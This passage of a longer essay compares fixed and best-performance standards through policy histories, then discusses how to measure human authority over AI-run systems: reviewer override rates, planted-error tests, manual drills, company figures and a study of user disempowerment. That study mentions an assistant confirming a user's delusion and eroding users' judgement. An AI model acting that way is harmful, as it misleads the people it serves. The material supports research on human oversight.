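At a discount rate of 5 percent, a target that moves all the way to the last result leaves about 5 percent of the original incentive. A target that moves a fifth of the way leaves only 20 percent. With a bonus of 1 and an effort cost of 0.5, extra work would be worthwhile over the long run only if the target moved less than a twentieth of the way each year.

This is a serious difficulty for the antidote Meadows preferred. A standard equal to one's best past result could be even worse than the one in the example, because a single exceptional year remains the target until somebody beats it. Meadows' fixed standard avoids the problem. Her jogging example avoids it too, but only because the runner both sets the target and benefits from running further. The ratchet effect appears when one person sets the target and another has to meet it. Meadows mentions such a case in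 a different context, where government departments spend money pointlessly at the end of the year because they'll be given less next year if they don't.

People do behave this way when the incentives are clear. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, had laboratory participants play firms and workers over more than one period. The firms did not know how able their workers were, and could demand more from anyone who revealed high ability. Without competition, many able workers restricted their output, as the theory predicts. Competition in the labour market almost eliminated this restriction, whether conditions favoured the firms or the workers. The effect therefore seems strongest where people are stuck with one employer or regulator who learns from what they do. The doctors in Alabama had much less to fear, since they received information rather than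 a bonus that shrank as they improved.

### Using other people's results

One response to the ratchet effect is to base each person's target on what others achieve. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed this for regulated companies such as local monopolies. If a regulator sets a company's price according to that company's own costs, the company gains little by cutting them. Shleifer proposed setting the price at the average cost of the other companies of the same kind. A company that cuts its costs then keeps the whole saving, because its costs don't affect its price. This works only if the regulator is willing to let a company with high costs fail.

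Shleifer's yardstick compares each company with the average of the others rather than the best of them, and leaving out the company's own result protects the incentive. The achievable benchmark doesn't leave it out. In McCarthy and Guo's example, one facility supplied 33 of the 87 patients behind the benchmark, so it was partly being compared with itself. Recalculating without it would lower its benchmark from 90.8 to 89.7 percent. The change is small here but could be large in an industry with only three or four companies.

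Companies can also make the yardstick ineffective by colluding. Suppose there are two workers like the one above, and each one's second target is the other's first-year output. Both make 10 units in the second year. The table shows their payoffs over the two years, after subtracting the cost of effort.

| Output in the first year | First worker | Second worker |
|---|---|---|
| Both make 10 | 4 | 4 |
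| Both make 6 | 6 | 6 |
| First makes 10, second makes 6 | 8 | 2 |

Each worker gains by making 10, whatever the other does. So if they can't coordinate, they both work hard, as Shleifer intended. But both would be better off if they both held back, and two people who work side by side every day may well agree to do that.

Something like this happened on a British fruit farm. *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2005) describes pickers whose pay depended on how their output compared with the average of the others in the field, so fast work by one picker reduced everyone else's pay. When the farm switched to a plain rate per kilogram, the average picker's productivity rose by at least half. Under the old scheme, pickers had held back more when they worked among friends, but only when they could see one another. This suggests that they were keeping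 to an understanding rather than simply being kind. Doctors spread across a state, who may never learn who else is in the comparison, would find such an understanding much harder to keep.

The other weakness is that people and companies work under different conditions. A water company in the mountains has higher costs than one on a plain, through no fault of its own. Shleifer proposes adjusting the yardstick statistically for differences that the regulator can observe. This works for the differences that the data capture, but the nursing home doctor with the aggressive patients could reasonably reply that the data missed some. A standard based on the very best makes the problem worse, since the top performers probably include those with the easiest conditions as well as those with the most skill.

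### Rule beating and wrong goals

Meadows warns of two further problems that apply to her own remedy. The first is rule beating, which means obeying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. When Vermont required a complicated approval process for dividing land into plots of ten acres or less, the state ended up with an unusually large number of plots just over ten acres. The second is seeking the wrong goal, which means faithfully pursuing a target that doesn't measure what matters. In the early days of family planning in India, officials set goals for the number of contraceptive devices implanted, and some doctors implanted them without patients' consent.

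A best-performance standard is particularly exposed to both, because it makes everyone follow whoever has the highest score. The small-sample correction guards against luck but not dishonesty. A clinic that recorded foot examinations it never did would rise to the top of the ranking and raise the benchmark for honest clinics. The wrong goal can do harm even when everyone is honest. In the Canadian trial, the organisation that issued the reports decided against using the top tenth as a benchmark because doctors aiming for the lowest rate might have taken the drugs away from patients who needed them.

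Top Runner produced a well-documented case of rule beating. Its fuel economy standards divided cars into weight classes and set easier targets for the heavier ones, so a manufacturer could get an easier target for a car just below a boundary by adding a little weight. Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, found that cars clustered just above the boundaries. They estimated that manufacturers had responded to the standards by adding an average of 110 kilograms to about a tenth of the cars on the Japanese market. Heavier cars use more fuel and are more dangerous to other people in a crash.

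Meadows advises treating rule beating as useful information and redesigning the rule, since stricter enforcement usually distorts behaviour further. Replacing the weight classes with a smooth scale would remove the reward for crossing a boundary, though each extra kilogram would still make the target slightly easier. A single target for all cars would remove any reward for adding weight, but makers of large family cars would then say that the regulator was comparing them with companies that only made small ones.

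## What happens to fixed standards when performance falls short?

A fixed standard avoids the ratchet effect, but people who miss it can repeal it, redefine its terms or exempt more and more cases from it instead of improving. In a 1991 column, Meadows named American goals for acid rain, the federal deficit, wetlands and beaches that she thought were slipping. After 35 years, we can check what happened to them.

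### The acid rain cap

Sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power plants turns into acid in the air and comes down in rain. Meadows complained that the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act called for lower emissions, "but not for rain that's normal". She did not mention that the law also contained a fixed standard of the kind she recommended. From 2010, it capped the total emissions of the country's power plants at 8.95 million tons of sulphur dioxide a year, however much electricity they produced. They had emitted about 15.7 million tons in 1990.

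The government sets the cap by issuing a limited number of allowances each year, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires a plant to hold one for every ton it emits. Plants can trade allowances. Suppose one plant can cut a ton for $100 and another for $400, and each has to cut 1,000 tons. Without trading, they would spend $500,000 in total. If the first plant cuts 2,000 tons instead and sells 1,000 spare allowances to the second for $250 each, the cuts cost $200,000. Both plants are better off, and total emissions are the same.

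Enforcement is largely automatic. Plants must measure their emissions continuously and send the agency hourly figures every quarter, according to J. J. Keller, a company that sells compliance services. For each ton not covered by an allowance, a plant pays a fine and gives up an allowance from the following year. Congress set the fine at $2,000 and tied it to inflation, so by 2008 it was over $3,000. Power Magazine, a trade publication, put the average price of an allowance that year at $179, so complying was much cheaper than paying the fine. It reported that every plant complied and that emissions were 7.6 million tons, already below the limit set for 2010.

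The environment improved too. EPA (2024) reports that sulphate falling in rain and snow in the eastern United States dropped by 73 percent between 2000–2002 and 2020–2022. Lakes and streams in the Adirondacks, the Catskills and New England became better able to neutralise acid. EPA's *Progress Report* also states that the average concentration of sulphur dioxide in the air fell by 94 percent between 1980 and 2022, although that period starts well before the cap.

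The cap did not cause all of this. EPA attributes the fall in coal plants' emissions to regulation, market factors and changes in the industry. Railway deregulation in the 1980s had made it cheaper to carry low-sulphur coal from Wyoming to plants in the Midwest, so some would have switched to it anyway. Later, many coal plants closed because natural gas had become cheap, and the 2012 mercury rule and other new regulations forced further cuts.

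The cap required emissions to fall by about 6.8 million tons from the 1990 level. By 2022 they had fallen by more than 14.7 million tons, to below 1 million. As a rough upper limit, the cap's direct share was therefore less than half of the total reduction, and cheap coal accounts for some of the fall it required.

The price of allowances helps show when the cap was restraining emissions. When plants were paying $100 or more for permission to emit a ton, the cap was evidently holding some of them back. The price plunged after a federal appeals court struck down a stricter rule in 2008, and by 2012 allowances sold at auction for less than a dollar. A price that low suggests that few plants needed more allowances, so by then the cap was restraining hardly any of them.

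Meadows was right that limiting emissions is not the same as requiring normal rain. But a cap on emissions was much easier to enforce than a standard for the rain would have been, because it could be applied to particular chimneys and their owners, while the sulphur that falls on one lake comes from many plants.

### Deficit targets

In 1985 Congress applied something close to Meadows' first antidote to its own budget. The deficit had reached $212 billion, and a law known as Gramm-Rudman-Hollings set a deficit limit that would fall each year and reach zero in 1991. If officials forecast a deficit above the limit, the president had to order automatic cuts, half from defence and half from other programmes. Between 1987 and 1990 a forecast could exceed the limit by $10 billion without triggering the cuts.

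The table compares the targets in the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) with the actual deficits in the Clinton White House's *Budget Deficits*. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Target set in 1985 | Target set in 1987 | Actual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 171.9 | – | 221.2 |
| 1987 | 144.0 | – | 149.8 |
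| 1988 | 108.0 | 144.0 | 155.2 |
| 1989 | 72.0 | 136.0 | 152.5 |
| 1990 | 36.0 | 100.0 | 221.2 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64.0 | 269.4 |
| 1992 | – | 28.0 | 290.4 |
| 1993 | – | 0 | 255.0 |

The targets may have helped at first, since the deficit fell from 5.1 percent of GDP in 1986 to 2.8 percent in 1989. But the actual deficit came within $10 billion of its target only in 1987. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down the trigger for the automatic cuts because it gave an official of Congress power over the president. Congress repaired the trigger the next year but also raised the targets and gave itself two more years to balance the budget.

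The targets also encouraged rule beating. Officials checked the deficit against the target using a forecast based on conditions in August, so the government could come closer to the target by delaying payments or selling assets, without changing long-run spending or taxes.

In the autumn of 1990 officials estimated the coming year's deficit at $147 billion, against a target of $64 billion. Because Social Security, Medicaid, food stamps and other programmes were exempt, the law would have cut eligible defence programmes by 34.7 percent and other eligible programmes by 31.6 percent. Phil Gramm, one of the sponsors, later said that the aim had been to force a compromise by threatening the cuts, never to trigger them. In that sense the law worked, because Congress and the president agreed on a plan to reduce deficits by $500 billion over five years, though they also abandoned the fixed targets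 as the main control.

Congress replaced the deficit targets with caps on the spending it approves each year and a "pay-as-you-go" rule that new laws on taxes and benefits must not, taken together, increase the deficit. Congress could control these, whereas the deficit also depended on the economy. The deficit fell to 1.4 percent of GDP by 1996, and the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, which campaigns for lower federal debt, records surpluses from 1998 to 2001. The new rules probably helped, but Congress also raised taxes in 1993 and the economy grew quickly. In December 2002, Congress avoided approaching automatic cuts by setting the pay-as-you-go balance to zero.

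Congress passed a new pay-as-you-go law in 2010, which is still in force. Officials record the cost of new laws on a five-year and a ten-year scorecard, and a debit for the year triggers automatic cuts. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* reports that between 2010 and 2025 Congress kept $7.83 trillion off the ten-year scorecard by excluding particular laws, and removed another $6.85 trillion by erasing existing balances. The conditions for automatic cuts have never been met. A Federal Register notice (2026) says that no cuts were necessary this year either, because Congress had again set both balances to zero.

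The deficit for fiscal 2026 was $1.99 trillion, according to Reuters' *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). This is more than seven times the 1991 figure, but the economy has grown and prices have risen. As a share of GDP, the deficit rose from 4.6 percent in 1991 to an estimated 6.2 percent in 2026, as Lawder (2026) reports in *US starts 2027 fiscal year with record October budget deficit*. Meadows' figure for 1991, "over $300 billion", turned out to be too high. Her broader worry looks better founded now than in 2000, when the budget was in surplus.

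### Wetlands and beaches

Meadows also wrote that President George H. W. Bush had just dropped the goal of "no net loss" of wetlands. She was apparently referring to a proposal to define wetlands more narrowly, which the government never adopted. Later presidents repeated the original goal, but the country has rarely met it. *Status and Trends of Wetlands in the Conterminous United States* (Lang, Ingebritsen and Griffin, 2024) reports a net loss of 221,000 acres between 2009 and 2019. In nearly 70 years of records, the country achieved no net loss only once, in the early 2000s.

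Within that total, marshes, swamps and other wetlands with vegetation shrank by 670,000 acres, while wetlands without vegetation grew by 488,000. Farmed wetlands, which belong to neither group, lost another 40,000. Nearly all of the gain came from ponds, and the survey counts ponds on golf courses, farm waste ponds and flooded mines as wetlands. A new ornamental pond can therefore offset the loss of a swamp of the same size in the national total, although it does much less to hold back floods or support wildlife.

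The loss of vegetated wetlands is also more certain than the overall net loss. Lang and colleagues estimate areas from aerial images of 5,048 sample plots, and their margins of error give a plausible range of about 70,000 to 370,000 acres for the overall net loss and about 570,000 to 770,000 acres for the loss of vegetated wetlands. The report recommends a stricter goal of no net loss of vegetated wetlands. The distinction matters at the state level too. Minnesota lost about 140,000 acres of forested wetland between 2006 and 2020, despite its 1991 no-net-loss law.

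This is still far better than in the middle of the last century, when the country was losing over 400,000 acres a year. Some of the improvement came from the "Swampbuster" provision of 1985, under which farmers who drain wetlands to grow crops can lose federal subsidies. The government also pays farmers to protect and restore wetlands. According to slides published by NAWM, an association of wetland managers, farming went from the largest cause of wetland loss to a source of net gain after these measures. No one faces a comparable penalty when the country as a whole misses its goal.

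In 2023 the Supreme Court also changed the legal meaning of a wetland by limiting federal protection under the Clean Water Act to wetlands with a continuous surface connection to larger bodies of water. Lang and colleagues use a biological definition, so the ruling doesn't alter their figures, but it removes protection from many of the wetlands they count.

In 2000 Congress required coastal states to adopt limits on bacteria in swimming water at least as protective as the federal ones, and offered them money to test beaches and warn the public. The law went further than the uniform warning Meadows disliked, because it included a standard for the water itself. Reported closures and warnings later rose far above the 1,400 she mentioned. But that number rises when states test more often as well as when the water gets dirtier, so it can't show whether American beaches are cleaner than in 1991.

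### Every pupil proficient by 2014

The No Child Left Behind Act, which President George W. Bush signed in January 2002, set a fixed standard that every pupil should be proficient in reading and mathematics by 2014. Schools that received federal money for poor pupils and repeatedly missed their yearly targets first had to let pupils transfer, and eventually faced a change of staff or management. But each state wrote its own tests and chose its own pass marks, so it could bring more pupils up to the standard either by teaching them better or by making the tests easier to pass.

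The federal government also gives its own test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress, to a sample of pupils in every state. Researchers use it to compare the states' pass marks. If 70 percent of a state's pupils pass the state test and 70 percent score at least 229 on the federal one, the state's pass mark is equivalent to a federal score of about 229. The match is approximate because the two tests don't measure exactly the same skills.

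The National Center for Education Statistics' *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* found that in 2009, 35 of 50 states had a pass mark for fourth-grade reading below the federal level called Basic, which represents only partial mastery. None reached the higher level, Proficient, but that level is deliberately demanding and does not mean ordinary performance for the grade, so falling below Basic is harder to defend. In 2013 the highest and lowest state pass marks were 76 points apart, which the Center describes as about twice the standard deviation of pupils' scores.

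The evidence that states lowered their standards is more mixed. The researchers found 79 cases in which a state substantially changed a reading or mathematics test between 2005 and 2009. The pass mark became less demanding in 40 of them, became more demanding in 25 and stayed about the same in 14. But in the 34 cases between 2007 and 2009, it became more demanding in 21 and less demanding in only 5. Low standards were common, but many had been low from the start, and some states were raising theirs even as the deadline approached.

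States' reports of progress were often too favourable as well. In at least half of the 40 states that kept comparable tests between 2007 and 2009, the change in the share of pupils passing the state test differed significantly from the change on the federal test. In most of these states, the change on the state test was more favourable.

The target ended in stages. As 2014 approached, more and more schools missed their yearly targets, and Congress could not agree on a new law. In 2011 the Obama administration began offering states waivers from the deadline if they adopted standards to prepare pupils for college or work and made other reforms. More than 40 states received one. In December 2015 Congress replaced the law with the Every Student Succeeds Act, which kept the annual tests but let states set their own long-term goals.

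Pass marks then became much more demanding. Yee and Cramer (2026), in a later edition of *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales*, found that 26 of the 48 states they followed had fourth-grade reading pass marks below Basic in 2013, but only one did in 2019 and two in 2022. The waivers' conditions may explain part of this. Another likely reason is that raising a pass mark no longer put schools at greater risk of punishment for missing an impossible deadline. If so, dropping the fixed target of 100 percent made it easier for states to keep an honest definition of proficiency.

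Higher pass marks had not produced better readers by 2022. The average fourth-grade reading score on the federal test fell from 222 in 2013 to 220 in 2019, and to 217 in 2022, after the pandemic had closed schools. As in the simulations, a stricter standard did little without a way to raise performance to meet it.

### Four outcomes

These histories can be sorted into four outcomes, although some standards went through more than one.

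| Outcome | Clearest case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Performance recovers | Acid rain cap | Emissions fell below the limit and stayed there |
| The standard is repealed | Deficit targets of 1985 | Congress loosened them in 1987 and replaced them in 1990 |
| Its terms are redefined | Proficiency under No Child Left Behind | States chose the pass marks, and some lowered them |
| Exemptions grow | Pay-as-you-go law of 2010 | Congress excluded costly laws and reset the balances |

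No Child Left Behind began with convenient definitions, moved to waivers and ended in repeal. The "no net loss" goal for wetlands is closest to redefinition, but nobody had to rewrite it because the national count already treated ponds as wetlands. Exemptions are not always a sign of decay. Most people would accept a larger deficit during a war or a pandemic, and Europe's rule against fully automated decisions has always allowed exceptions. Exemptions become a problem when the people bound by a rule can excuse themselves from it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

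The most important difference between the cases seems to be whether those bound by the standard could change it. Power companies had to obey the acid rain cap and couldn't change it. Congress tried to bind itself with the deficit rules but could undo them by passing another law. States had to meet the proficiency target but also decided what proficiency meant. Legal devices can make a rule harder to weaken, but they help less if somebody can change the measurement instead.

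Feasibility also affected whether the standards held. Power plants could burn cleaner coal, install equipment to remove sulphur or buy allowances, and the fine for failing was large enough to matter but small enough to impose. No school system knew how to make every pupil proficient, and few people expected the government to make a cut as drastic as a third of much of its budget. The cap may have succeeded mainly because compliance was cheap, and it might have failed as the deficit targets did if every ton had cost $3,000 to remove.

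These few cases can't separate the two explanations, because the acid rain cap had both advantages. They also can't show how often fixed standards fail. Meadows picked her examples because she thought they were getting worse, the acid rain cap is famous because it worked, and No Child Left Behind is famous partly because its central target failed. A systematic study would need to start with a list of fixed standards chosen before anyone knew how they turned out.

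### Policy drift

A standard can also fail through policy drift, in which a rule's effects change because circumstances change while its text does not. This can happen without anyone repealing the standard, redefining it or granting an exemption. In 2004 the political scientist Jacob Hacker described how American social programmes had come to protect people less well because they had not adapted to new risks, even though their formal rules had changed little.

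Congress has never tied the federal minimum wage to prices, so its value falls whenever prices rise, until Congress votes for an increase. It reached $7.25 an hour in July 2009 and was still $7.25 sixteen years later. Consumer prices had risen by about half, so an hour's pay at the minimum bought roughly a third less, even though employers who paid it were obeying the same rule as before. Many states now require more, which protects workers there but does not restore the federal standard.

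This kind of drift can be deliberate. Hacker pointed out that opponents of a programme may find it easier to block an update than to win a vote for repeal. They also attract less attention, because there is no particular day on which the standard falls. The fine for breaking the acid rain cap did not drift, because Congress linked it to inflation. But the cap stayed the same while emissions fell far below it, so it gradually stopped constraining them. A standard based on the best past result would have tightened as emissions fell.

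Policy drift differs from drift to low performance because nobody has to lower the standard. The two can still reinforce each other if people get used to the results of an outdated rule and stop asking for an update. A rule that a person must review every refusal an AI system proposes could weaken through policy drift if the number of cases grows while the wording stays the same. A reviewer with 20 cases in an eight-hour day has 24 minutes for each, but with 200 cases has less than two and a half minutes.

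## How can human authority over an AI-run system be measured?

A reviewer may sign every decision whether they have half an hour for each case or less than two and a half minutes. Someone who checked only the signatures would conclude in both cases that people decide everything. Fixed and best-performance standards are of little use for human authority unless someone can measure the difference between the two cases.

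### What a measure has to capture

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) reviews research on "meaningful human control". Liu and Xu say that people should set the system's goals and be able to reject or change its output in important cases, with enough understanding and time to make an informed choice. The choice must also take effect. If a doctor corrects an AI diagnosis and the software discards the correction, the doctor has no real control. Liu and Xu acknowledge that the term has no universally accepted definition, and they don't offer a scale for measuring such control.

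One of these conditions can hold while another fails. In a benefits office, ministers might keep firm control of the eligibility rules while the reviewers lose control of individual cases. Or the reviewers might be excellent while the supplier changes the system's objective without telling anyone.

A measure should also cover whether the office could do the work without the system. If it could not, staff might still overrule a particular refusal, but managers would find it very hard to reject the whole system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly includes replacement options among the things that keep delegation reversible.

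### Share of decisions and review time

The simplest indicator is the share of decisions that people make, but it depends heavily on which decisions are counted. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions in which people used its AI model Claude for programming. In a typical session, people made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most decisions about how to do it.

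A smaller share doesn't always mean less control, either. In the same sessions, people who knew more about the subject got Claude to do more work per instruction. An expert who hands over a well-defined job probably has more control than a beginner who discusses every line. The result also varies with the kind of use. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, classifies just over half of conversations on the chat website as collaborative, while automated use dominates when other software calls Claude directly.

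The share of decisions also measures formal authority only, since a manager who approves every proposal unread still counts as making all the decisions.

Review time is more informative, though mainly when it is very short. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months after software flagged them. The doctors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, which is too short to weigh the facts of a case. Cigna disputed the report.

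A long review time proves much less. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 software firms in which human review had become the bottleneck. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, which apparently describes the same study, reports that review times rose by 49 percent and requests for review nearly doubled. Reviewers may have read more carefully, the code may have been harder to follow, or it may have waited longer in a queue.

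Average review time also hides how reviewers divide their time among cases. Someone who passes 95 cases in ten seconds each and studies another five for half an hour each averages about 100 seconds a case, the same as someone who spends 100 seconds on every case. The first may be the better reviewer if those five cases were the ones that needed attention.

### Why the override rate misleads

The override rate is the share of the AI system's decisions that reviewers change. It depends on the quality of both the reviewers and the AI system, so it measures effective authority only indirectly.

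Suppose an AI system proposes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and reviewers override 200 of them, or 2 percent. At least three situations would produce that override rate.

| Situation | AI errors | Overrides | Errors caught | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong in 2 percent of cases; reviewer catches every error | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| AI wrong in 10 percent; reviewer catches one error in five | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
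| AI wrong in 10 percent; reviewer overrides 2 percent at random | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 1,160 |

In the last row, the reviewer catches 20 errors by luck and turns 180 correct decisions into wrong ones. The office would do better with no reviewer, although its override rate is the same as in the office with a perfect reviewer.

In general, let the AI system be wrong with probability *e*. Let the reviewer override a wrong decision with probability *c* and a correct one with probability *f*. Then

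override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

One observed number cannot determine three unknowns, so nobody can interpret a change in the override rate without more information. If overrides fall from 4 percent to 2 percent over five years, the AI system may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped looking. The second would be drift to low performance, but it would look the same as improvement on this indicator.

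The office can tell the two situations apart by rechecking a random sample of the decisions that reviewers accepted. If it rechecks 500, it should find no errors in the first and about 41 in the second. The people doing the recheck should not see the AI system's recommendation, or they may defer to it too. This method works well where a right answer exists, as with an income limit, but less well for judgements such as whether a family needs help, because two competent people may disagree without either being wrong.

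### How often do reviewers defer to wrong advice?

Experiments have found reviewers who catch only about one error in five. In 2023 the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that the participants believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and the researchers made 12 of the other 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right assessment about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, at 82 and 46 percent.

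In a trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported in 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI each diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73 percent on average, compared with about 85 percent for the others. Since only half the cases had planted errors, the drop on those cases was presumably about twice the average drop of 12 points. No group worked without advice, so the trial doesn't show whether the misled doctors did worse than they would have alone. It does suggest that training people to use AI is not enough to make them reliable reviewers.

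In both experiments, errors were far more common than they would be in a system anyone would want to use, so the results are probably too favourable to the reviewers. In a 2005 study by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. If the same holds for reviewing AI decisions, people will miss a larger share of an AI system's errors as the system becomes more accurate.

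### Planted errors, appeals and manual drills

An office can run such an experiment on itself by inserting known errors into the cases that reviewers see and counting how many they catch. Airport security already does something similar with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The result estimates *c* directly, so it is probably the best single indicator of whether a reviewer can detect a bad decision.

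Planting errors to test reviewers has several weaknesses. The office has to remove the planted errors before they harm anyone. It also needs to plant many of them, since a reviewer who catches 10 out of 50 could plausibly have a true catch rate from 11 to 33 percent. Wolfe's result means that planting many errors may make reviewers more alert than usual. The office can also plant only the kinds of error it has thought of, and an AI system may fail in ways nobody has imagined.

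A high catch rate doesn't show that reviewers have the power to overrule the system. A reviewer may spot an error and approve the decision anyway, because overriding it takes a long form and a conversation with a manager. So an office should record what reviewers noticed separately from what they changed, and check that each change took effect.

Reversals on appeal draw on people outside the office, who know things about their own cases that no reviewer does. But few people appeal. In 2023, according to the health policy organisation KFF, patients or their doctors appealed about 12 percent of refusals by private Medicare plans to approve treatment in advance, and more than 80 percent of those appeals succeeded at least in part. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so that success rate can't be applied to all refusals, though some of the refusals that nobody appealed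 may also have been wrong. An office could also reduce its number of reversals by making appeals harder, so that number is of little use without knowing how many people knew they could appeal and how many did.

None of these indicators shows whether people could run the function without the AI system. To find out, the office has to turn the system off for a while in a drill. Volume matters as much as skill. If the system handles 2,000 cases a day and the office has ten trained reviewers who can each decide 20 a day, they can do a tenth of the work. A drill with a hundred selected cases would not reveal that shortfall. An announced drill with the most experienced staff would also overstate what the office could do on an ordinary day.

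Skills may fade quickly. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI assistance, before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after. Records of the doctors' performance with AI assistance would not have shown this fall. The study was observational and covered only a few months before and after the introduction, so other changes at the centres may explain some of the fall.

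### What AI companies have measured

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their work people still direct. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company allocates computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate.

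In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

Anthropic's figure of 26 percent for work led by AI can't be compared directly with the 12 percent left when Google DeepMind's 88 percent is subtracted from 100. Anthropic's figure covers research and development, which includes choosing and interpreting experiments, while Google DeepMind's covers changes to code. The companies also use different criteria for whether a person or AI led the work. If Claude planned and carried out a project and a researcher redirected it once, Anthropic could reasonably count the project as led by AI, and Google DeepMind could just as reasonably count the resulting code changes as steered by a person.

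Figures from within one company can look just as inconsistent. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports Google's April figure for the share of new code that AI generated and engineers approved. This doesn't conflict with the 88 percent, because an AI system can write all the code in a change that a person directed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives a share about three times as large as the 26 percent, because writing code is a much smaller part of authority than leading the work. It also reports that human code review had become the bottleneck inside the company, which may be a better indicator of human control there than either percentage.

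A reader's comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raised a further problem with shares. The fraction of work that AI does does not reflect how AI changes which work a company takes on. Suppose people complete 100 projects a year and AI then makes another 35 worthwhile that nobody would have attempted before. If AI leads all 35, its share rises from zero to 26 percent, although people still lead the same 100 projects. People could also lose authority while keeping a large share of the work, if they took on many small tasks and AI took over the few that set the company's direction.

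Outsiders can't easily check any of this. METR, an outside evaluator, had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers go faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it would not have settled everything. Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several organisations regular access to its internal data, and that they will monitor key metrics such as these. This would make the figures more trustworthy, but no easier to compare with other companies' figures unless all the companies agreed on definitions.

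### Measuring influence over individual users

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studies people's control over their own beliefs and choices when they talk to an AI assistant. The researchers used AI models to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They define a conversation as disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. A transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. For instance, a conversation has severe potential to distort beliefs if the assistant confirms a user's delusion about a government plot.

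Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, the potential to distort beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. That would still be 76,000 conversations a day for a chatbot with 100 million a day, an illustrative total that Sharma and colleagues consider conservative. Around 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software, which made up about 40 percent of all use.

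The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user who sent a message the assistant had written and later said "it wasn't me". They found distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations (roughly 720) and distorted actions in 0.018 percent (roughly 270), but no distorted value judgements. These figures are probably too low, because some users who regret following the advice may never return to say so, and others may never realise that anything went wrong.

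The ratings warrant some caution. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the team used Claude to judge conversations with Claude. When they compared Claude's ratings with those of human raters, over 95 percent were within one level. But the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so a rater that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

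Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had sent in as feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They don't know why, and the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. Users also rated these conversations higher than average. If people like the exchanges in which they give up the most judgement, user satisfaction is a poor measure of human authority, and a company that trains its models to please users in the short term may weaken that authority unintentionally.

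Sharma and colleagues could study only single conversations, so their results don't show who controls a bank, a ministry or a newspaper. Their definition of disempowerment also excludes most loss of skill, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS doesn't count as disempowered. This exclusion is reasonable for an individual user, but less so for an institution that may one day have to turn its AI system off.

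### An index for a whole society

There seems to be no established index of human influence over society as a whole. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* expresses the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control as a subtraction, but acknowledges that neither quantity has an agreed measure. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) warn that people could lose control gradually without noticing, and call for a clear definition of this process and for methods to detect it.

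The most developed formula comes from Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They designed it as a goal for AI systems to pursue, but it could in principle serve as an index. It measures a person's power by the range of goals the person could achieve. If *C* is the probability of achieving a particular goal, with a discount for delay, individual power is

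*I* = log₂ (sum of *C*² over all possible goals)

A person who can achieve any of eight goals immediately and with certainty scores log₂ 8, or 3. If each goal has only an even chance, the sum is 8 × 0.25 = 2 and the score falls to 1. Heitzig and Potham then combine people's scores in a way that gives most weight to the weakest. In a simple version, the total is

*P* = −log₂ (sum of 2^(−*I*) over all people)

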